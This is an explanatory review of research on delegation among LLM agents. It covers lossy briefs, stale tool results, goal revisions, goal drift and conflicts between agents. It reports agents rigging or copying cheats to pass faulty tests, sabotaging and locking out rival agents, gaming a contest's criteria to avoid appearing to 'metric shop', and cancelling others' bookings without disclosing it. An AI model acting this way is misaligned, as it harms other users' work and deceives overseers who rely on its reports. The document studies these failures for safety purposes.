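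Some rules take several rounds to work out, so an agent that has seen only one round may not realise that an odd observation matters. If it leaves the observation out, the next agent cannot combine it with its own. Better instructions did not help. On the ten hardest games for GPT-6.1 Sol, the score was 1.57 out of 5 when the agent was asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and 1.65 with a plain request. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, presumably because the notes then had room for raw observations.

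So a form with fields for stop status and prerequisite can preserve a requirement that someone has already identified, but not a fact whose importance nobody has recognised yet. To recover such a fact, whoever writes the next brief needs the original record. The loss may be smaller in coding, where a successor can reread the files. *Handoff Debt* (2026) covers 2,172 runs in which one coding agent took over another's interrupted task. According to Liu, handoff material reduced the successor's work but had a smaller effect on whether the task was solved, and that effect varied by model.

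### When the brief asks a different question

These studies all concern omissions, but an orchestrator can also distort a goal by adding to it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found this in ordinary web searches for batches of simple facts, such as the release years of five books. The other three datasets covered the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. Each dataset included both older facts and ones from after the models' training data ended.

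One experiment compared a single agent that had a search tool with an orchestrator that had none but could delegate to subagents that could search. The orchestrator received only the subagents' final answers. In forced delegation, it had to pass each item to a subagent. In optional delegation, it could also answer from memory. Each kind of delegation was compared with the single agent 32 times, across four models, four datasets and two periods. Forced delegation was less accurate than the single agent in 21 comparisons and more accurate in 10. Optional delegation was less accurate in 22 and more accurate in 7.

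| | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 0.89 alone to 0.35 with forced delegation, but Qwen3-30B did better with it in six of its eight comparisons. Some of the recent datasets were small, with only 12 Nobel questions and 20 book questions, so individual comparisons are less reliable than the overall pattern.

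A shortage of searches does not explain the result. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. The orchestrator could call subagents 10 times, and each call allowed two searches and three pages, for a total of 20 searches and 30 pages.

One cause was that orchestrators added wrong details to their briefs. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The subagent replied 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title referred to. When it was forced to delegate, these additions were right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for recent ones.

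The user's request contributed to this. In the example prompt quoted in the paper, the user asks for "the release year for each of the following" and lists titles without mentioning books. A single agent can correct a wrong guess when the search results come in, but an orchestrator has to commit to its guess in the brief before anyone has searched. The fuller kind of brief that Anthropic recommends would not help if the extra details were wrong.

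The subagent sometimes had the evidence to correct the mistake but didn't use it. GPT-5 described *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, as a film. The subagent saw the novel in its results three times but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. However, banning added details would also exclude helpful ones. In another case, naming the author helped a subagent find the right book.

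Subagents also failed to report problems with their searches. When a website refused access to a page, the single agent still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The single agent could see which source had failed and try another. An orchestrator that receives only an answer may send the next subagent to the same blocked site. The comparison is only suggestive, because the items that ran into blocked pages may not have been equally hard in each setup.

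Some orchestrators disbelieved correct reports, but this was rare and accounts for little of the lost accuracy. One subagent correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator thought it was 2022 and decided the subagent was wrong. Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. They asked for the same work again after 6.4% to 8.8% of correct answers, which wastes effort but need not produce an error.

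Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the prompts. Telling subagents to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still about half of what it achieved alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches had almost no effect. The researchers did not test a fix for wrong details in briefs. Giving each subagent the user's full request alongside its own part might help, since a subagent that sees all five titles can more easily tell that they are books.

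All four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) date from 2025. Newer models may write better briefs, but they will also get questions about events after their training.

### Differences between models

*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik et al., 2026) compared six models on tasks in which an agent delegates to one or more subagents and merges their results. The completion scores were 0.86 for Palmyra X6, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.70 for Gemini 3.1, 0.58 for GLM 5.1, 0.45 for Gemini Flash 3.5 and 0.42 for Qwen 3.6. The paper concludes that delegation requires a minimum level of ability, and that a system should switch it off for models below that level.

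Employees of Writer wrote the paper, and Writer makes both Palmyra X6 and the orchestration software in the test, so they have an interest in the result. The evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine kinds of ability, so the delegation scores are based on very few tasks, and the gap between 0.85 and 0.86 is meaningless. The gap between the top and bottom models is more believable, because the weaker models also struggled with other complicated features of the software. But the evaluation didn't test the same tasks without delegation, so we can't tell from the scores whether delegating helped.

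*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well eight models did when they delegated and when they worked alone, using 166 office and research tasks. On the tasks each model chose to delegate, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 26% less often than when it worked alone, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 15% less often. Kimi K3 succeeded about 29% more often, and Qwen 3.8 Max about 19% more often. So a strong model can complete many delegated tasks and still do worse than it would have alone.

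The models' choices about what to delegate may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents on 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers had marked as not needing them, compared with 16.8% for Kimi K3. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, a subagent's failure carried over into the final result. Ding and colleagues do not separate failures caused by a bad brief from those where the subagent did the work badly despite a good brief.

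## What do agents do when the goal or the facts change while they work?

A brief can reach a subagent intact but go out of date before the subagent finishes the work. In the shop example, the interface subagent was right to convert prices to cents until the owner wrote again. Researchers have measured what a single agent does after a change like this, but they have barely studied whether an orchestrator tells its running subagents about it.

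### A tool result is a snapshot

A tool result in an agent's context is a copy that does not update when its source changes, like the price of 19.99 in the shop example. Database engineers call a similar problem a stale read.

Liu and colleagues count an observation *o* of a resource *R* as stale at step *j* if *o* ∈ *C*(*j*) but *o* ≠ read(*R*, *j*), where *C*(*j*) is the agent's context at that step and read(*R*, *j*) is the result of a fresh reading. An agent that relies on a stale observation can still be right by luck. In their free-shipping test, the old threshold of 100 led to a wrong answer for an order of 60, but it would have given the right answer for an order of 120.

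Their remedy is a program called Concord, which sits between the agent and the files or databases it reads. It works in three steps:

1. Registration. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, which version of the source it was and which lines it covers. It also records where the result sits in the context, and keeps an index from each source to all the results taken from it, including those held by other agents.
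2. Invalidation. When a source changes, Concord uses the index to find the results that might be out of date. It then checks whether the edit overlaps the lines the agent read, so a change to line 400 does not invalidate a reading of lines 1 to 50.
3. Reconciliation. Concord repairs the context according to a policy that the developer sets. It can insert the new text, attach a warning, hide the old text or make the agent read the source again. The version that Liu and colleagues tested corrected small edits in place. After larger edits it hid the old text and required a new reading.

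### Warnings help only if the agent looks again

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions that each required facts from several documents. They planted a false version of at least one fact and restored the original as soon as the agent had read the false one. The files were then correct, but the agent's context still contained the false version. Without planted changes, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

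| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Forced comparison of the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the forced comparison, the agent had to view the differences between the two versions before answering. This worked fairly well, but Concord used 46% fewer tokens.

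The alert named the changed file but let the agent decide whether to read it again. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread a file after the alert, and 6 of 22 when it did not. An orchestrator that only tells a subagent "the pricing file has changed" may get similarly mixed results. It would probably do better to send the new contents or require the subagent to reread the file.

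Agents also often fail to check when they have an obvious reason to. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an unclear reply to an operation such as a booking, so the agents could not tell whether it had gone through. In 235 of 310 cases, the agent neither successfully looked up the result nor successfully retried the operation.

In every question of the Concord experiment, a fact was set to change just after the agent read it, which engineers call a race. GLM 5.2's 25 wrong answers out of 40 therefore estimate the chance of an error once such a change has happened. How often stale observations cause errors in ordinary work also depends on how often facts change between being read and being used, which the experiment does not show. If 1% of the facts an agent relied on changed in that interval, the same error rate would make about 0.6% of its answers wrong.

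The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset based on Wikipedia, so the models may have known some answers without the files. They wouldn't have that advantage with a company's private code. The tested version of Concord also detects only edits made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss a change made by another program.

### Plans that outlive their facts

Concord corrects tool results, but not the plans, summaries or decisions that an agent based on them. Suppose the checkout subagent has read 19.99 and written "multiply prices by 100" in its plan. If Concord changes the 19.99 to 1999, the instruction to multiply stays in the plan.

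The problem is harder to spot when one agent makes the plan and another carries it out. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give an example in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*. A planner writes a plan to ship an order, and the customer then cancels the order. A second agent retrieves the latest versions of both the plan and the order. A check for outdated records finds nothing wrong because neither has a newer version, but the agent follows the plan and ships the cancelled order.

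Their program, PlanFence, compares three versions of each fact before an important action:

- *F*, the version the plan was based on
- *C*, the version held by the agent about to act
- *H*, the current version, according to whoever is responsible for that record

The action goes ahead only if *F* = *C* = *H* for every relevant fact. In the shipping example, *C* and *H* match, but *F* is the order as it was before the cancellation, so PlanFence asks for a new plan based on the current facts and checks again. If a mismatch remains or a record is missing, it blocks the action.

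This check depends on the surrounding software. When an agent stores a plan, the software must attach the exact version of every input the agent received, and it must declare which inputs matter for each action. PlanFence does not check undeclared inputs. Declaring too many inputs is safer than declaring too few, because it causes only some unnecessary replanning and blocked actions.

Chen, Wang and Brinton first ran 30 workflows without any checks. Only three of the acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on one. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement but took the wrong action because it followed the old plan. The researchers decided how to measure stale plans after inspecting these runs, so they treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as a test.

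They then ran 30 workflows with five agents each and changed one requirement between planning and action. All 30 succeeded with PlanFence, and none succeeded with a check that only fetched the latest facts. The comparison is biased against such checks, because the agent had already chosen its action when the new facts arrived.

A fairer version fetched the facts first. The agent then adapted its action in 28 of the 30 workflows, but none finished correctly. A later agent, the auditor, read the old state and undid the correct action. PlanFence avoided this by also giving the auditor the checked facts. An orchestrator may therefore need to update both the subagent that acts on a change and any subagent that reviews its work.

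A shared store that kept the same records of each plan's inputs also succeeded in all 30 workflows. So the records seem to be the important part, and PlanFence is one of several ways to use them.

PlanFence works poorly when facts change faster than an agent can replan. In a simulation where replanning took two seconds and the relevant facts changed twice a second, it blocked all 30 actions. Blocking is safer than acting on an old plan, but it leaves the work undone.

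Agents can also fail to adjust when a teammate changes roles. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes agents that notice the change but carry on with an action they chose for the teammate's old role. It proposes interrupting an action only when new observations contradict the assumptions behind it, because replanning after every change would waste too much work.

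### When the user revises the goal

Several benchmarks change the task while an agent is working. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 181 such web tasks. In one example, a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and then rules out overnight flights. Later the user allows them again if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the search results, so faster and slower agents receive it at a similar point in the task.

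The five models tested fully completed between 28.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 43.1% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the tasks, but the tasks were difficult even without revisions. For 30 of them, the researchers also gave the agent every requirement at the start. Scores were higher with revisions in 32% of the comparisons, lower in 28% and the same in the rest. The revisions in these 30 tasks only added requirements, so the comparison does not cover cases where the user withdraws one and a stale goal would do the most damage.

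The agents' first actions after a revision were a poor predictor of the final result. By the researchers' measure, agents responded appropriately 67% to 69% of the time. When GPT-6.1 Sol responded appropriately, it satisfied 59% of the revised requirements on average, compared with 47% when it did not. For the other four models, the difference was only two to five percentage points.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of a change more carefully in *SWE-Shift*. They let a coding agent work up to a certain point, save its history and files, and then run it from there twice, once with a change and once without. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, with the change made at nine points. Every system did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged runs and 24.79% of the changed ones.

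This drop does not measure how often agents keep pursuing an outdated goal. A revised goal is only one of the 12 kinds of change in the benchmark, which also include edits by collaborators and changes to tools. Runs with a change also had to pass extra checks, so an agent could write correct code and still fail. For example, some agents had to look at the current state after the change and before their first edit.

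All 17 systems scored zero on stale-evidence cases, in which the agent relies on a result that describes an earlier state. To get credit, an agent generally has to succeed both with and without the change. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of two stale-evidence cases and two cases with revised goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed the unchanged version of all four. The change therefore cannot explain why the agent got no credit in these cases.

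In one of the clearer failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a feature. The agent used the feature at first but later removed it. All 39 original tests passed, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the removal.

The timing of a change also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's score for succeeding both with and without the change was 20 percentage points lower when the change came late than when it came early. The Claude systems also did worse with late changes, but the DeepSeek and Kimi systems did slightly better. Some subagents may therefore be harder to redirect once they are well into a task.

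*AGIBenchmark* gives a cleaner estimate of the harm from a correction. Its agents did the same final task under two conditions: they either had the right information from the start or began with an old version and received an explicit correction. The test covered 15 open-weight models and 24 tasks, for 360 model-task pairs. In 52 pairs, the agent succeeded with the right information from the start but failed with the correction, and in 20 the reverse happened. The net loss was 32 pairs, or about nine percentage points. Each agent had only one attempt per condition, so some of these differences are due to chance.

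### Restating the goal works better than starting again

Giving the agent a single statement of what the user now wants should help if old requirements interfere with new ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Combining the original request and its revisions into one instruction raised the average share of requirements met from 0.647 to 0.718, and the agent needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser lowered the share to 0.586 because the agent lost its progress.

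Listing the current requirements also helped when the user changed the request before the agent acted. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations included more replaced and withdrawn information. In a separate test, a system that listed the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467.

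The evidence is mixed on whether to remove the agent's earlier history. Removing it made almost no difference on the web tasks. But on Huang and colleagues' coding tasks, removing the old dialogue gave the largest further improvement in four of the five systems tested, after agents had already received a notice of the change and a fresh view of the current state. The results may differ because a coding agent's progress is saved in its files, whereas a web agent may need its history to remember what it has found. Even with all three measures, the coding agents' paired success rate was only 11% to 18%.

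### Three places where a revision can stop

All of these goal-revision benchmarks test single agents that receive the change directly. No published study appears to measure how often an orchestrator passes a revision to subagents that are already running. In the shop example, this could go wrong when the owner writes that the public interface must keep using dollars while the interface subagent is converting it to cents.

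The message may reach the orchestrator but not the interface subagent. The orchestrator has to read it in time, realise that it affects the subagent and be able to redirect that subagent. Not every system allows this. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for research tasks, the orchestrator chooses at each point whether to dispatch workers, wait or finish, but has no option to change a running worker's assignment.

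*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) lets the orchestrator cancel a running subtask and modify it. But its instructions warn that cancelling is expensive, and advise letting a subtask finish unless its screenshot and results so far show that it is beyond recovery. That advice is sensible for a struggling subagent, but the interface subagent may be converting prices correctly. Its screen would then show no reason to stop it, because the reason is in the owner's message.

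According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in Claude Code can message another session on its own initiative. The experimental agent teams feature also lets users message any team member directly. The owner could then tell the interface agent about the dollars, but the lead agent might not know the plan had changed.

A revision can also get lost or delayed in transit. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to this problem, simulated three agents repairing a water network. One agent received an update that the team should deliver bottled water instead, and it had to pass this on to the other two. The agents were peers, with no orchestrator. In the main test, only the agent that received the update was a language model, and the others followed fixed rules.

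Although the model had help, including a filter that removed some unsuitable actions, the team finished on time in only one of four scenarios. In one failure, the model told one teammate about the change, but the other did not receive the news before the deadline. The researchers then required the model to send the update to both teammates before doing its own work. The team succeeded in all four scenarios with this rule, but failed in all four with a general reminder to coordinate.

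Four scenarios with one small model are not enough to estimate a failure rate for orchestrators. An orchestrator with no work of its own would also be less distracted from passing on a message. Still, the rule is simple, and developers could easily adapt it by having the program list every running subagent that a revision affects and keep the list open until each subagent has received the revision.

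According to Anthropic's documentation, a message between agents contains only text, not the sender's history or files. If the orchestrator writes "keep the interface in dollars" without giving the reason, the subagent may not realise that partner websites depend on the existing format.

Finally, a subagent can receive a revision and not act on it. Its context still includes the old brief, a plan to convert everything to cents and perhaps a dozen files it has already changed. A reply of "understood" is weak evidence that it has adopted the revision. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues told a small model to acknowledge a new objective, adopt it and pass it on. In each of three attempts, the model acknowledged the objective three times and did nothing else.

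The results from single agents suggest that the orchestrator should send the subagent a complete new brief and let it keep any work that is still valid. The orchestrator should also say what to do with finished work that the revision has made wrong, such as the interface files already converted to cents. Nobody has yet tested this approach on running subagents.

Some systems let the subagent start the exchange. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can pause and ask the orchestrator to revise its task. This helps when a subagent detects that it is stuck or uncertain, but the interface subagent would have no reason to ask, because its brief is clear and it has no sign that anything has changed.

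An investigator who sees only the finished interface, with prices in cents, cannot tell how far the owner's message got. Kim and colleagues make the same point with three constructed runs that have identical summaries. In each summary, no required tasks were completed and one agent acknowledged the new objective. But in one run an agent ignored the update, in another an agent never received it, and in the third an agent tried a forbidden shortcut. To distinguish such cases, the system has to log when it sent the update, when each subagent received it, and when each subagent first did work that fit the new goal.

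## Do subagents abandon their assigned goals, or hold to them too firmly?

A subagent can lose its goal even when nobody changes it. In the shop example, the database subagent is briefed to produce a correct conversion, but it edits the tests until they pass. In experiments, recent models mostly keep their goal when someone merely argues for a different one, but they are much more likely to drop it when they see a bad example in another agent's work. Agents can also hold to their goals too firmly and pursue their own task at the expense of everyone else's.

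### The original test of goal drift

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the stock-trading test that Menon and colleagues used. The agent's goal was either profit or low emissions, and it received news articles and emails that favoured the other one. The messages contained complaints and arguments but never an order to change its goal.

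The researchers compared each run with a baseline without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agent more forcefully that this was its only goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

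Another version of the test is closer to what a subagent does. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, notice that it had, and then return to cutting emissions. Despite forceful instructions, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer profit phases made the drift worse. The agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already held than to buy new unsuitable ones. A subagent with the same weakness would do its new work correctly but leave its earlier work unchanged.

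To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier turns with random text, drift increased with the number of these turns. This suggests that agents drift partly because they imitate the pattern of what came before, but the evidence is tentative because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

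### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

The models in that test date from 2024, and newer ones do better. Menon and colleagues put several of them under pressure for 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted more than slightly. They then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps, with instructions that still named profit as the only goal.

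Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, now moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. In a harder version, where the record included 32 steps spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, the same lapse Arike and colleagues had found.

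Drift was much smaller in a second setting, where the agent ordered a queue of emergency patients and had to put insured patients first, under pressure to favour the sickest. The drift score was the number of wrongly ordered pairs of patients divided by the number of possible wrong pairs. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices may explain the difference, but with five runs per experiment they could not test this. A drift score also measures only departure from the assigned goal, and in this setting many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients first.

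An ordinary subagent has some protection against inherited drift because it starts with a brief and a fresh context. A fork lacks this protection because it copies the whole conversation. A stronger model that takes over a weaker one's transcript lacks it too, and a developer may well switch models because the weaker one is going wrong. Inheriting a good transcript might help. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcript than its own, although most of the individual differences were not significant.

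### When a role or a subgoal takes over

Displacement can also happen without outside pressure or a bad example. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) describes an agent that needed to identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search, about a film, found her, but it then ran three more searches on the same film. The agent treated learning about the film as the task, when it had been a step towards the answer.

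An agent's role in a team can also make it hold to its goal too firmly. A verifier that gives too much weight to stopping wrong answers will reject right ones as well. Each rejection starts another round of revision, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The drift is hard to catch because each step looks reasonable by itself.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate model, the steering agent, to watch for this. It receives the overall goal, along with every step of the work in a single-agent system or the handoffs in a multi-agent system. At each update, it quickly estimates how likely an intervention is to affect the outcome. If the likelihood is high enough, it reasons at length and writes an intervention. In a multi-agent system, it can attach guidance to a handoff or reject the handoff and ask for another attempt.

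For training, the researchers took intermediate points from earlier runs and tried several interventions at each one. They let every version run to the end and compared the results with runs that had no intervention. The importance of a point *s* was

*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|,

where *G* is the number of interventions tried, *R*ⱼ is the average final score after intervention *j*, and *b* is the average score without one. The quick estimate learned to rank points by *q*. Because *q* uses absolute differences, it is also high at points where intervening does harm, so the slower reasoning had to learn which interventions help. The agents doing the task were not retrained.

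The scores below measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones, averaged over seven sets of questions, with 100 as a perfect score.

| System | No steering | Untrained steering agent | Trained steering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search agent, about one intervention per task | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Team with five roles, steering at every handoff | 42.5 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

Without training, the steering agent made the team perform worse and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. It seems to have made the same mistake as the overzealous verifier. A supervisor is another agent with its own role, and that role can also displace the overall goal.

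The trained version's gains in the team came mostly from questions that require several steps. On one set of these questions, the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9, but scores fell by about three points on two sets of simpler questions. This is consistent with the steering agent freeing agents from subgoals they are stuck on, since a one-step question has few subgoals. However, the study scored answers and did not measure drift directly. In the single-agent test, the steering agent also used a stronger model than the search agent, so some of the gain may come from better search ideas. Intervening during the work still appears to help, because the same stronger model added 6.7 points when trained as a steering agent, compared with about three as a planner and two as a final checker. The single-agent tests used small open models, and stronger agents may have less to gain.

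### Cheating that spreads between agents

Subagents can also abandon a goal by following their teammates' example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that cheated to pass the faulty test had put passing the tests ahead of solving the problem within the rules.

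Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have treated the word "accepted" partly as permission. Of 68 lone agents who read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated with no example to copy. Agents who copied a cheat often cited its acceptance in their written reasoning. An automatic test had approved the code, but nobody with authority over the task had changed the rule.

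Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A rejected submission still contains code that passes the faulty test, so agents may learn the method from it even though the reviewer rejected it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

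Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater, and no submissions carried labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much weaker once a cheat had been accepted. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. An orchestrator should therefore run hidden tests before it marks work as accepted, as Vaid recommends.

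The habit carried over to new tasks mainly when the conversation continued. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So a fresh start protects against bad habits as well as inherited drift, although a short note can leave out useful facts, as Liu's text games showed.

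These rates apply to tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking of the two companies' models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three examples from a cheating agent, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

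The type of cheat probably explains part of this. In Hu and colleagues' study, the example copied most often was a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass and looked like ordinary testing code. When the example instead ended the test program early, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 15% to 19% of submissions. The studies also used different versions of the models, so neither ranking can be relied on for a new model or a new cheat.

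An orchestrator that doesn't cheat can still increase cheating by assigning work to agents that do. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators can come to favour these agents. Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Three agents and one server

An agent that never gives up its goal causes different trouble when the goal conflicts with someone else's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Since the program could end up in only one language, at least two had to fail or stop. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

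All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop; and runs that never settled.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

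The 98% reflects only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out but later reversed this, so the run counted as a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

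The agents had no right to choose among the three instructions, even by a contest. A user might have needed a particular language because the company's staff knew it, and the contest would not have measured that. The contest can still be defended, because two of the three instructions had to fail anyway, a contest does less damage than sabotage, and the fastest version may have been the best choice. In many of the better truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which ended the fighting without giving up anyone's goal.

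### Finishing the job at another agent's expense

Agents also put their own task first in less extreme situations. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in three coding tools on 268 cases where another task already held something the agent needed, such as a file lock, disk space or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and caused the other one to fail. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max in the same tool.

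In one case, a user asked an agent to book a room for eight people and send invitations to a client. The only suitable room was reserved for a team's regular meeting. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room and reported only that it had arranged the client meeting.

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered with the other task anyway, so failure to notice the conflict doesn't explain most of the interference. When agents reported the conflict to the user, they left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of runs.

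In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked for disclosure, the agent's report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. An orchestrator that received such a report would treat the job as successful, and might then blame the other subagent for its failed work.

Every case in the test contained a conflict, so the 44.5% rate does not estimate how often agents damage each other's work in normal use. The agents also had the access they needed to interfere, which a developer could withhold. A one-sentence request to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

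### Who may change the goal?

Making agents hold their goals more firmly would reduce some of the drift described above but could also worsen conflicts over shared resources. Making them more flexible could have the reverse effect. In the stock-trading test, an instruction to ignore everything except the goal helped agents resist complaints. A subagent that followed such an instruction on a shared server would have little reason to protect anyone else's work.

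A model can hold firmly to a goal in one situation and not in another, as two further tests by Menon and colleagues show. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal, without sending a message about the change. In the other, the standing instructions named profit, and a user message immediately asked for low emissions instead. The table compares these results with those for taking over a drifted transcript. The Gemini, Qwen and Claude rows are for the standard versions, without extended reasoning.

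| Model | Takes over a transcript that drifted under pressure | Standing instructions change after 15 steps | User message contradicts the standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Keep the assigned goal | Adopt the new goal | Follow the standing instructions in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the standing instructions more than any other model except the two GPT models |
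| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shows some drift | Keeps the old goal | Usually follows the user |

Qwen3-235B was both too firm and too flexible. It kept pursuing a goal that its instructions had replaced, but gave up a goal that was still in force when a weaker model's record conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed a change to its standing instructions but usually accepted a change from a user.

Whether an agent should accept a change depends on who is making it. The interface subagent in the shop example should switch back to dollars when the owner says so, but not because a neighbouring subagent has switched, a test passes, or another agent proposes a contest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, applies a similar standard to drifting objectives, under which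 a safe agent distinguishes its authorised goal from a newly suggested one and asks for confirmation before changing its goal or scope.

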